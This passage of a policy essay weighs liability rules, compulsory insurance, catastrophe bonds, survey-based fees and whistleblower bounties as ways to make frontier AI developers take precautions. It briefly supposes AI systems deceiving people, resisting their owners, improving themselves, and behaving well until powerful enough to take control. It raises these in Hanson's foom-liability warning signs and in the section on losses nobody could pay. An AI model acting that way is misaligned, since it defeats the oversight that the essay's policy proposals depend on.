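The precaution pays for itself once the cover exceeds $100 billion. The bottom two rows are closer to the amounts of cover a company could buy. In his 2025 paper, Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and he recommends a mandate that starts at about $2 billion. At those levels, a fairly priced premium would not persuade this developer to take the precaution. A realistic mandate therefore has to work mainly through the conditions that insurers attach to their cover, unless someone other than an insurer carries most of the risk.

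Even without insurance, richer developers take more care. A developer worth $800 billion could pay the whole $200 billion, so it would buy the $60 million precaution anyway. But it would spend at most $400 million to halve the same 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion accident, when $2.5 billion would be justified.

### The liability rule under the policy

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. If no court would hold a developer liable for an accident, the insurer expects no claims, and the right premium is close to zero whether or not the developer takes precautions. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* on frontier AI suggests that insurance could by itself make companies take into account the harm they do to others. Weil and Arnold (2025) object that developers might not be held liable because of gaps in existing law, new safe harbours, a federal law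 that overrides state liability, or weak enforcement.

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a company pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays either way. Negligence can give a company too poor to cover the damage a stronger reason to take precautions. If a court would treat the $60 million precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing after an accident, while one that skips it could lose its whole $20 billion. The precaution then removes an expected loss of $20 million, compared with $10 million under strict liability. Any developer worth more than $60 billion would take the precaution under negligence, but under strict liability it would have to be worth more than $120 billion.

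Courts usually judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so if no developer takes a precaution, none is negligent for omitting it. Trout adds that a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer that its clients not adopt better safeguards, because a better safeguard at one client raises the standard by which courts judge the others. Strict liability removes this incentive. It also leaves less to dispute in court, so an insurer gains more from preventing accidents than from contesting blame.

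*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) offers workers' compensation as a precedent. In the 1910s, American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and labour law also changed in those years, so insurers can't be credited with the whole decline.

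Neither rule helps with an accident so large that nobody could pay for it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for such accidents in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fault behind the $200 billion accident is fifty times as likely to cause a small accident that the developer survives. If a court adds $4 billion (a fiftieth of $200 billion) to the damages in each small case, the developer faces the full expected cost of the large one. Halving the risk is then again worth $100 million a year to the developer.

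*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises four objections. This use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Small accidents that reliably signal large ones may be hard to find, and courts' estimates of the connection would vary widely. Companies might also decide that hiring good lawyers is a safer investment than preventing accidents. Finally, the damages can grow larger than a developer can pay. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, they would add $200 billion to each small case, and the developer would be judgment-proof again.

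The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical version in 2023 and called it foom liability, after a slang word for an AI system that suddenly improves itself out of control. Damages would follow the formula D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and N is the number of warning signs, out of a list of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include the system improving itself, deceiving people and resisting its owners. If M is $1 million, F is 2, and three signs contributed to $10 million of harm, the developer owes $88 million. A court would only have to establish which signs were present, but legislators would have to choose F, which involves guesswork that would otherwise fall to the jury.

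### Borrowing from nuclear power

In the 1950s, American utilities would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made plant operators liable for accidents, required them to hold insurance, and promised government money for damage beyond what that insurance covered. In return, insurers pooled their capacity in one body, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Later amendments replaced most of the government money with contributions from the industry. Each site now carries about $500 million of private cover. If an accident causes more damage than that, reactor owners across the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total, which *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes as the maximum insurance available to the industry.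 No accident has yet required these contributions.

European countries layer their coverage differently. Under the Paris Convention, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the American scheme to AI. Legislators would first define a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The definition might refer to a sum of money, particular technical failures, threats such as biological weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. The law would make the developer strictly and exclusively liable for such events. "Exclusively" means that victims could not also sue the company that built an application on the model, so several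 firms would not each have to insure against the same accident. The law would also cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance.

Trout argues that capping a developer's liability far above its assets, and requiring insurance up to the cap, puts more money at stake than before, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. He suggests that a cap much higher than $200 billion would lead developers to do less, but not to take more care. He also expects premiums to correct for optimism. The developers that pull ahead are probably those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay according to someone else's estimate.

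Insurers would have to pool their capacity to offer cover on this scale. Because the pool would have no competitors, Trout expects it to model accidents in detail, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules. He points to the power that private inspectors have gained in the nuclear industry. When one utility ignored warnings, the industry's inspection body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

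However, Trout later estimated that commercial insurers could supply perhaps a tenth of a $200 billion cap. All American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses of every kind, and $32.5 billion of claims from the attacks of 11 September 2001 led many of them to stop covering terrorism. The rest of the cap therefore has to come from the government, investors or other developers.

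### A government fee, set by survey

The government in effect carries the top layer already, because it cannot credibly promise to leave the victims of a disaster without help. The second of Trout's 2024 proposals would have it charge developers for this. Anyone training a model above a threshold of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would have to join. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the cost of each of several disasters. Perhaps once a year, it would survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size. The agency would multiply probability by cost to set a fee for each model size, and developers would pay that fee for every training run they started that year. The government would use some of the revenue to match developers' own contributions to safety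 research.

Nobody can check a forecast of a disaster that hasn't happened, so the survey needs some other way to reward honest answers. Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the highest scores go to answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts put a risk above 1%, but on average they expected only 10% to do so. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/10, about 1.1. The opposite answer, which 70% gave but 90% were expected to give, scores about −0.25. People who hold a view tend to think it more widespread than other people do, so experts have the best chance of giving a surprisingly common answer if they give their real view. This works only if each expert believes that most of the others are being honest.

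Developers have a reason to lie, since low estimates mean low fees. Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, so lying would only lower its rivals' fees. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine colluders and pay modest rewards to people who exposed them.

Trout criticises the fees that the government once charged nuclear operators for a similar indemnity. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so they encouraged no precaution except building a smaller plant. The same criticism applies to a fee based on compute. A developer that paid for the $60 million precaution would owe as much as one that didn't, at least until the next survey. The fee would then fall for every developer. To reward individual care, the survey would have to cover named companies, but most independent experts know little about what happens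 inside them. The scoring method can't fix that, because it rewards people for saying what they believe, whether or not they are right.

### Investors and rivals as insurers

A catastrophe bond moves the risk to investors. They put up, say, $1 billion, which a trust holds in safe assets, and the developer pays them more than the market rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, they lose the money and it goes towards paying for the damage. Otherwise they get it back. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used such bonds to cover earthquake risk.

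Investors put up the money for a catastrophe bond in advance, so nobody can go bankrupt owing it, and the interest rate they demand is a public estimate of the danger. But bondholders do not inspect anyone. The contract also needs a trigger for payment that nobody can dispute, which is much easier to write for an earthquake than for a disaster in which AI played some part. A $1 billion bond would cover only 0.5 per cent of the losses from the accident in the example.

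Shared residual liability, which Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in 2025, would make other developers pay whatever damages the responsible developer cannot. Suppose five richer rivals would together owe up to $150 billion for a small developer's accident, and their combined expected liability is $150 million a year. If a $60 million precaution would reduce that liability by $75 million, the rivals would gain by paying for it together. However, each rival would save only $15 million, so each would prefer that another paid. They would also need some legal power to inspect the small developer before they could know which precautions to pay for.

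The second layer of Price-Anderson puts the owners of American reactors in a similar position, which gives them a reason to accept inspection by one another. In AI, rivals with a right to inspect might use it to slow down a newcomer or learn its secrets. One catastrophe could also bankrupt the careful companies along with the careless one.

### What a bonding rule did in Texas

Oil wells provide direct evidence that compulsory cover changes behaviour. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to arrange private cover, usually a bond, for environmental damage they might be unable to pay for. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to measure the law's effects. Producers renew their annual state licences in different months, so the rule applied to some earlier than others, and Boomhower could compare those already subject to it with those not yet subject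 to it.

The effects were concentrated among small firms. An earlier version of the study reports that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, most of them small and with worse environmental records than average. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. According to the same summary, insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record.

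The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this. Large drillers could already pay for the damage they did, so the rule gave them little new reason to be careful. A similar rule for AI would probably affect start-ups more than Google or Microsoft, and some of the improvement would come from start-ups closing. A regulator who worries about competition would see those closures as a drawback, but they might be welcome to one who worries that too many companies can release a dangerous model.

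The rule did not solve the problem for good. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that Texas had over 12,000 wells without a solvent owner by April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The standard Texas bond for an operator with 100 or more wells has been $250,000, enough to plug between one and 12 wells.

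Companies also avoided liability by selling their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that owners across the United States often sell wells, especially the least profitable ones, which tend to go to companies with lower revenue. Wells that are sold are less likely to end up plugged. An AI developer could similarly move a risky model into a thinly funded subsidiary, so a duty to insure would have to apply to whoever holds the model's weights.

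### Two decades of cyber insurance

Software companies are a closer comparison than oil producers, and insurers have a worse record with them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers have tried for more than twenty years to make their customers' computers more secure and have largely failed.

For most of that time, companies had to report only breaches of personal data, so insurers knew little about how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Insurers usually assess a new customer with a long questionnaire, which misses details such as how the company has configured its encryption. They avoid more intrusive checks for fear of losing business, so they base most premiums on revenue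 or industry. This is close to the flat premium in the example above, because a company that improves its security still pays about the same.

Insurers have sometimes made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. The lawyers they provide after an attack may discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because victims could use the record against the company in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to insure, partly because the victim of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used AI to write the malware. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

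Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their risks quite well in aggregate. Although the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion in 2017, they paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims, below the 40 to 60% that insurers usually aim for. He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, but Schwarcz and Wolff say ransomware claims began rising in 2019, before the pandemic. The profits are also partly due to policy terms that exclude or limit catastrophes, as Trout acknowledges, and they don't show that insurers made anyone safer.

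Even crude premiums can discourage excess, because they rise with the scale of a company's operations. A developer that rushes out more models to more customers pays more, even if the insurer cannot judge its safeguards. Trout also notes that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on a few safeguards to demand, such as a second login step. Insurers could test an AI model cheaply while it is running, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. The improvements in cyber insurance are real, but they are recent and concern fairly common attacks, so they provide little evidence about how insurance would work for a disaster that has never happened.

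### When insurers prevent accidents

The 2025 paper by Trout tries to explain why insurers prevent accidents in some industries and not in others. Insurance can improve safety only where something else already makes companies careless, because otherwise it just adds moral hazard. The insurer also needs a reason to work on prevention. An insurer with thousands of small customers can wait for claims and adjust its prices later, but one that could lose billions on a single customer studies in advance how an accident might happen and sends inspectors. Insurers that specialise in one industry do this better than general ones, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record.

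Trout therefore recommends a mandate that applies only to a few frontier developers and covers only catastrophes. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and the insurer would need a high financial rating. It could not be a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and if the law accepted them, the parent companies would still bear their own losses. Trout hopes developers will form a mutual insurer. If they don't, the government could force insurers to set up a joint pool.

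The running example shows why he wants a single insurer. With $2 billion at stake, an insurer saves only $1 million a year in expected claims if the developer takes the $60 million precaution. If the insurer insists on the precaution, a competitor can offer cover without requiring it for a slightly higher premium, and the developer will switch. A joint pool has no competitor, and since the developer pays for the precaution, the pool loses nothing by insisting. Members of a mutual would be spending their own money, so they would vote for the precaution only if they also feared that a disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. Nuclear operators did submit to one another's inspections for that reason, but only after the Three Mile Island accident.

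Nuclear insurers also offer some evidence that pricing is possible with very little data. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers were closer to the truth. Since premiums include a margin for profit and uncertainty, the insurers may have expected damage less often than their premiums implied. Pricing each plant individually seems to work too. American Nuclear Insurers adjusts each plant's premium after its engineers inspect the site, and the adjustments correlate with the federal regulator's safety reports.

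Insurers do badly with dangers they have not thought of. Before September 2001, they usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. When Covid arrived, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modelled pandemics, but business interruption insurers had not imagined long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout would therefore require AI insurers to regularly work through disaster scenarios, as the federal terrorism insurance programme does.

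### What a developer can buy in 2026

Ordinary business policies still cover many everyday AI failures, such as a chatbot's false statements, mostly because their wording does not mention AI. But Trout cites new exclusions for generative AI from Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, and several start-ups now help insurers sell separate AI cover. Neither kind of policy covers most catastrophes. Insurers nearly always exclude acts of war, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any single claim. In January 2026 Trout reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for lawsuits over much smaller harms.

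Insurers told Trout they might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10% of the policy limit per year. Cyber policies typically cost between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year, eighty times the expected loss if the true risk is 0.1%. Such a high price could be useful because it leaves room for a large discount. If the insurer halved it for a developer that took the precaution, the developer would save $12 million a year, far more than the fair-price calculation suggests. But an insurer that charges a high price because it can't estimate the risk may see little reason to offer a discount. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million without government intervention.

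Legislators have shown little interest in compulsory insurance. In October 2020, the European Parliament did ask for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to insure. The proposed limits were €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other damage, which is tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. The European Commission's 2022 draft left out both requirements, and the Commission abandoned the draft in 2025.

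The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to carry insurance. California deliberately moved away from liability. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have strengthened it. Schwarcz and Wolff quote state senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both that bill and the later SB 53, describing SB 53 as "more focused on transparency". They approve of the change because incident reports would give insurers and regulators the data that both lack. Insurers would need that data under any liability rule.

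### A loss nobody could pay

If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, pay damages or collect them. No insurer can sell cover for that, and a government would be as unable to pay as a company. For people who think extinction is the main danger from AI, this is a serious objection to relying on insurance at all.

One reply is that the developer in the example takes the precaution because of this year's premium, not because of any payment after the harm. A government could therefore charge a fee for the risk of extinction without ever expecting to pay a claim. Trout accepts that his indemnity scheme would then in effect be a tax on danger.

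Weil and Arnold think such a tax is impractical because nobody can measure the risk from AI in advance. A rough calculation supports their view. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A developer would then owe $80 billion for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which would stop almost any project. At one in a billion, the fee would be $80 million, which a large developer would hardly notice. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by at least a factor of a thousand, so the fee would depend mostly on which experts the government asked. Charging nothing also relies on a guess about the risk, so a tax based on a rough guess may still be better than none.

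Weil's punitive damages avoid the need for the forecast because courts would impose them after a smaller accident, charging for the risk it revealed, but this works only if a smaller accident comes first. Trout argues more modestly that work to prevent insurable catastrophes should also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two have the same causes. Better security against theft and better containment of models during testing would plausibly help prevent both.

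The overlap may not exist in the worst case, however. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control would not cause small accidents first. Its insurer would receive no claims and might lower the premium each year, and courts would have no case in which to award punitive damages. A licensing authority can at least block a training run without first putting a price on extinction, but it too would need some evidence of the danger other than past accidents.

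## Paying insiders to report violations

Suppose a regulator makes the $60 million precaution from the running example compulsory. The developer still saves $60 million a year by skipping it, so a fine deters the developer only if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds $60 million. The fine has to exceed $600 million if the chance of getting caught is 10%, but only $150 million if the chance is 40%. If the chance is below 0.3%, the fine would have to be larger than the $20 billion the developer is worth, so no fine would work.

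Employees can change those odds a great deal. If ten people at the company know about the missing precaution and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is just under 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If a reward raises each person's chance to 5%, that chance rises to about 40%. Real colleagues don't decide independently, and some reports lead nowhere. But a small increase in each person's willingness to report can still mean the regulator doesn't have to threaten an enormous fine.

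### The employee's calculation

American reward programmes typically pay 10% to 30% of the money that the government collects. An employee has to multiply the potential reward by the chance of success and compare the result with what reporting might cost, which can be a lot at a frontier developer. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer who could never work in the industry again might lose ten years of that pay, or about $5.6 million.

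| Fine collected | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% | Chance of success that covers a $5.6 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | None is high enough |
| $150 million | $15 million | $45 million | 37% at the lower rate, 12% at the higher |
| $600 million | $60 million | $180 million | 9% at the lower rate, 3% at the higher |

The top row uses the maximum penalty under California's SB 53. The largest reward that penalty could fund is about half a year's pay, so adding a bounty to the law would achieve little unless the penalties also rose.

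Ten years without pay is a harsh assumption, since most people would find other work. But rewards arrive years later, and few people like to risk their careers. The government may also collect nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, describes one such case in its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A whistleblower saved investigators a lot of time by explaining complicated transactions. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had collected no money by then.

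All this limits how far a regulator can lower the fine when detection improves. A $150 million fine deters the developer only while the chance of detection stays at 40%, and that depends on whether employees think a share of $150 million is worth the risk of reporting.

### Dangers that break no law

A developer can do very dangerous things without breaking a rule. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical company that releases a model even though its own tests show that users can get the model to give extremely effective help with making a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, nobody can collect a bounty for reporting it.

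California's general whistleblower statute would not protect the employee either, because it covers only reports of violations. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation. An employee who warns the government about a danger that breaks no law could therefore lose their job and be sued. Broad confidentiality agreements make employees more afraid to speak up, even when a court might refuse to enforce them.

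SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. The harm must meet the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act (50 people or $1 billion) and come about in one of several listed ways. LawAI pointed out that a similar list in a draft left out a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. Ganz and Koch would drop the list and protect reports of any danger on that scale. The law's special protection also covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer on another team who sees the same test result has to rely on the general statute.

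The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would give wider protection nationwide. It would cover employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Companies could not use contracts to make people waive these rights. An employee whose company retaliated could get their job back with double back pay.

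Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers a reward. That is reasonable for lawful dangers, because an employee can report one in good faith without a court deciding who is guilty. Whistleblower protection should therefore cover more kinds of reports than a bounty does. A government could also pay a flat sum from public money for evidence of a serious but lawful danger, though officials would then have to decide what each warning was worth.

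A bounty could already target a few violations, such as a large developer's breach of its own safety framework under SB 53. But vague commitments in a framework are hard to violate, and licence conditions would give employees clearer violations to report.

### Thirty people who reported

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what leads people to report and what happens to them afterwards. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours researching each case, relying mainly on interviews and news articles.

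At least 87% of these whistleblowers seem to have had a moral motive, and 27% had a financial one. A third or more also held a grudge. Half of the whistleblowers first told somebody inside their own organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information), and four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped the careers of perhaps a fifth or a quarter.

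Only four of the 30 famous whistleblowers on the list reported through a legal process that could have paid them. Most people who would have spoken up only for a reward had none to hope for, so they kept quiet and never made the list. The list therefore can't be used to conclude that money matters little, or to estimate how many more reports a bounty would bring in.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only successful reports, and they tried to compensate by gathering what they could about colleagues who stayed silent. The fame of the cases probably distorts other results too. Only 13% of the sample sought anonymity, presumably because cases with a named whistleblower attract more attention. Cases involving retaliation also attract more attention, so retaliation could be less common among ordinary whistleblowers than in the sample.

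They compare their results with an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, all of whom had filed lawsuits that could earn them a share of the proceeds. The whistleblowers still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons for reporting, though people who may receive a large payment have good reason to describe themselves that way. Half of them also reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia, which are harder to dismiss as an attempt to look good.

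The deterrents that Beri and Baker found are more useful for designing a programme. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of the sample, social pressure at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report at least 40%. A reward can compensate for retaliation, but it doesn't reassure someone who expects the report to be ignored. It may also make the social pressure worse, because colleagues can say that the whistleblower did it for the money, an accusation that could hurt a lot in an industry as small and sociable as frontier AI.

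### Programmes that already pay

The oldest American evidence comes from the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of what the government recovers, often 15% to 25%. In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and these rewards are often available, but only 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

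Rewards may deter fraud as well as expose it. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis examined spending by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, after successful whistleblower lawsuits. Over the following years, Medicare saved several times the value of the settlements. Together the two studies make a fairly strong case that paying insiders works against overbilling. But a skipped safety test leaves much less evidence than overbilling, which produces invoices and always has a victim with an interest in recovering the money.

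Ganz and Koch report that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This is good evidence that insiders matter for detecting fraud, but it doesn't separate the effect of protecting whistleblowers from the effect of paying them.

The SEC's programme is the usual model for AI proposals. It pays 10% to 30% of the money collected when someone's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By the end of fiscal 2023 it had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Payouts then fell from more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 (SEC, 2024) to just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. Whistleblower Network News, a specialist news site, counted more than $88 million to 25 people in fiscal 2026 by August. The site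 calls the average award a historic low, which seems inconsistent with those totals unless a few large awards make up most of the money.

In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two individuals. Excluding those, the SEC made about one award for every 300 tips. This ratio understates the odds for a well-placed employee with documents, since many tips are vague or come from people with no connection to the company. But an employee who needs a 12% chance of success has no published figure to rely on. An AI programme should therefore probably publish success rates for different kinds of informant.

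The volume of tips is itself a problem. Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort them. Even with 50 people, and excluding the two prolific tipsters, each would have to sort about 300 tips a year, more than one every working day. An AI office would probably receive fewer tips, but sorting them would take people who can tell whether a safeguard works, and licensing bodies need the same scarce expertise.

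Payment may crowd out moral motives for reporting. Some people who would report a danger for free might feel insulted by an offer of money, or worry about looking greedy. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing overall, although its evidence on crowding out was mixed. If the overall effect is positive, crowding out is a drawback of the programme but no reason to abandon it. A programme can also let people decline the money or give it to charity, which would at least help researchers who want to warn the public without having their motives questioned.

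### The chip-smuggling bill

The closest thing to an AI bounty in American legislation is the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), which would pay informants 10% to 30% of any fines the government collects because of their tips. The bill targets smugglers who evade U.S. restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that have each conducted transactions of more than $100 million.

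The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version in April by 43 votes to 1, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The tracker's entry for the Senate version lists it as "held at the desk" in the House, awaiting further action. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed three other chip bills that were likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, this bill lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first. Few members have opposed it, so the main obstacle seems to be finding time for a vote.

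Bounties suit chip smuggling unusually well. Whether a chip went to a prohibited buyer is a clear question of fact, and an ordinary clerk can recognise the evidence in shipping records and payments. Non-citizens can also claim bounties, which matters because many of the people who see the chips arrive are abroad. However, informants receive a share only of what the government collects, and a network of shell companies may be hard to fine.

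Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce "may" pay an award, whereas the law behind the SEC's programme requires payment to anyone who qualifies. This difference would matter in a similar law for AI developers, because a researcher with $2 million of equity at stake, as Daniel Kokotajlo had when he left OpenAI, would want payment to be mandatory.

People can report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but may have to identify themselves to get paid. If only ten people saw a test result, the company could easily work out who reported it, so the law has to protect people even after they are identified. The bill provides double back pay but doesn't mention equity, which Ganz and Koch want AI laws to cover explicitly. They also recommend temporary permission to stay in the country for foreign employees, who can lose their visas when they lose their jobs.

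The Secretary would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and would have to open an investigation if it is. The whistleblower would then get an update at least every 90 days (the summary from Rounds's office says every 30). These deadlines address the fear that nobody will act. Sixty days is far too long if a model is due for release next week, so an AI office would need a faster route for urgent reports.

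The rules on eligibility are harder to copy. The bill generally refuses rewards to people who learn of a violation through compliance or internal audit work. It makes exceptions if they had reason to think that reporting was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm, that the company was obstructing an investigation, or that 120 days had passed since they told the company. The restriction is sensible because a company already pays these people to find problems. But at a frontier developer, safety testers and auditors are the people most likely to know that a model is dangerous. An AI law could keep the rule but add an exception for threats to life and shorten the 120-day wait.

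Whistleblowers who took part in the wrongdoing are a similar case. In the sample of 30, between 20% and 33% were complicit to some extent, and excluding them all would lose witnesses who know exactly what happened. The SEC reduces their awards, and did so four times in fiscal 2025.

A whistleblower's report about a frontier model may contain something worth stealing, such as the model's weights, or instructions that make an attack easier. LawAI recommends that reports go to a government office experienced in handling sensitive material, and suggests that making it the only protected channel could reassure developers about their trade secrets. It also notes that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring the competitor's staff. However, a single channel leaves employees with no other protected way to report if that office is slow or politically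 unwilling to act. Protecting reports to a second body as well, such as a congressional committee with secure facilities, would reduce that risk without protecting disclosures to competitors.

### False reports, late reports and smaller circles

A large reward encourages people to invent or exaggerate violations. Most bad tips only waste time, but those that lead to fines weaken deterrence, because a developer that may be fined anyway has less reason to obey. Suppose a developer that skips a required precaution has a 10% chance of a fine, but one that takes it still has a 5% chance because of false accusations. Obeying the rule reduces the risk by only five percentage points, so the fine has to be $1.2 billion to deter as much as a $600 million fine would without false accusations.

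The chip bill requires anyone seeking an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and lets officials ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible. The SEC can permanently bar those who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and barred five claimants in fiscal 2025. These penalties deter lying, but they do less about an honest engineer who wrongly thinks a safeguard is inadequate. A new programme could therefore start with breaches that are matters of plain fact, such as a hidden test result or an unreported incident. Disputes about whether a model is safe enough could go to experts first, with no reward offered.

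Delay is a subtler problem. In the cases where Beri and Baker could establish when the wrongdoing ended, it had typically lasted about three years. A developer that skipped the precaution for that long would save $180 million, so the fine needs to grow over time. But the employee's reward would grow with the fine, which gives the employee a reason to wait before reporting.

The July FRONTIER Act's penalty for hiding a verifier's report, up to $1 million a day, shows how strong the temptation to delay reporting could be. The bill has no bounty, but if Congress added one of 30%, an employee who reported after 100 days could collect $30 million, and one who waited a year could collect $109.5 million. Even if officials punished the delay by cutting the share to 10%, the employee who waited a year could still collect $36.5 million, more than the one who reported after 100 days.

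An employee whose reward is a share of the fine can gain by waiting to report while the fine grows. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025, so delay is a problem even where most violations involve only money. One solution is to base the reward on what the fine would have been a few weeks after the employee first had good evidence, which leaves time to find a lawyer. The company would still pay for every day of the violation, but waiting longer would not increase the employee's reward. The risk that a colleague may report first and take the whole reward also discourages delay.

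Companies can also respond by telling fewer people. In the earlier example, ten employees who each had a 5% chance of reporting gave a 40% chance of detection. If the developer tells only two of them, the chance falls back to just under 10%, which cancels the bounty's effect. Managers might also stop putting bad results in writing, or tell an insurer less. This secrecy would do more harm than the loss of a few tips, because safety work depends on engineers hearing about one another's failures.

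A company cannot easily keep violations secret, because it is hard to test a frontier model with only two people. A regulator can make secrecy harder by requiring developers to keep test records and give named safety staff access to them. It can also reward employees who report to the company first. The SEC may pay larger awards to people who used internal channels, which gives a well-run company the chance to fix a problem early. Ganz and Koch recommend anonymous channels that are independent of management, with monthly updates to the person who reported. A company that handles reports properly has less reason to worry about what its staff know.

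### Letting the informant keep the whole fine

Robin Hanson, the economist behind foom liability, has proposed a much more radical use of bounties, intended for crime in general. It combines them with insurance in what he calls a fine-insured bounty system:

1. Legislators set a fine for each offence.
2. Everybody must have a contract with an insurer that guarantees any fine they may owe.
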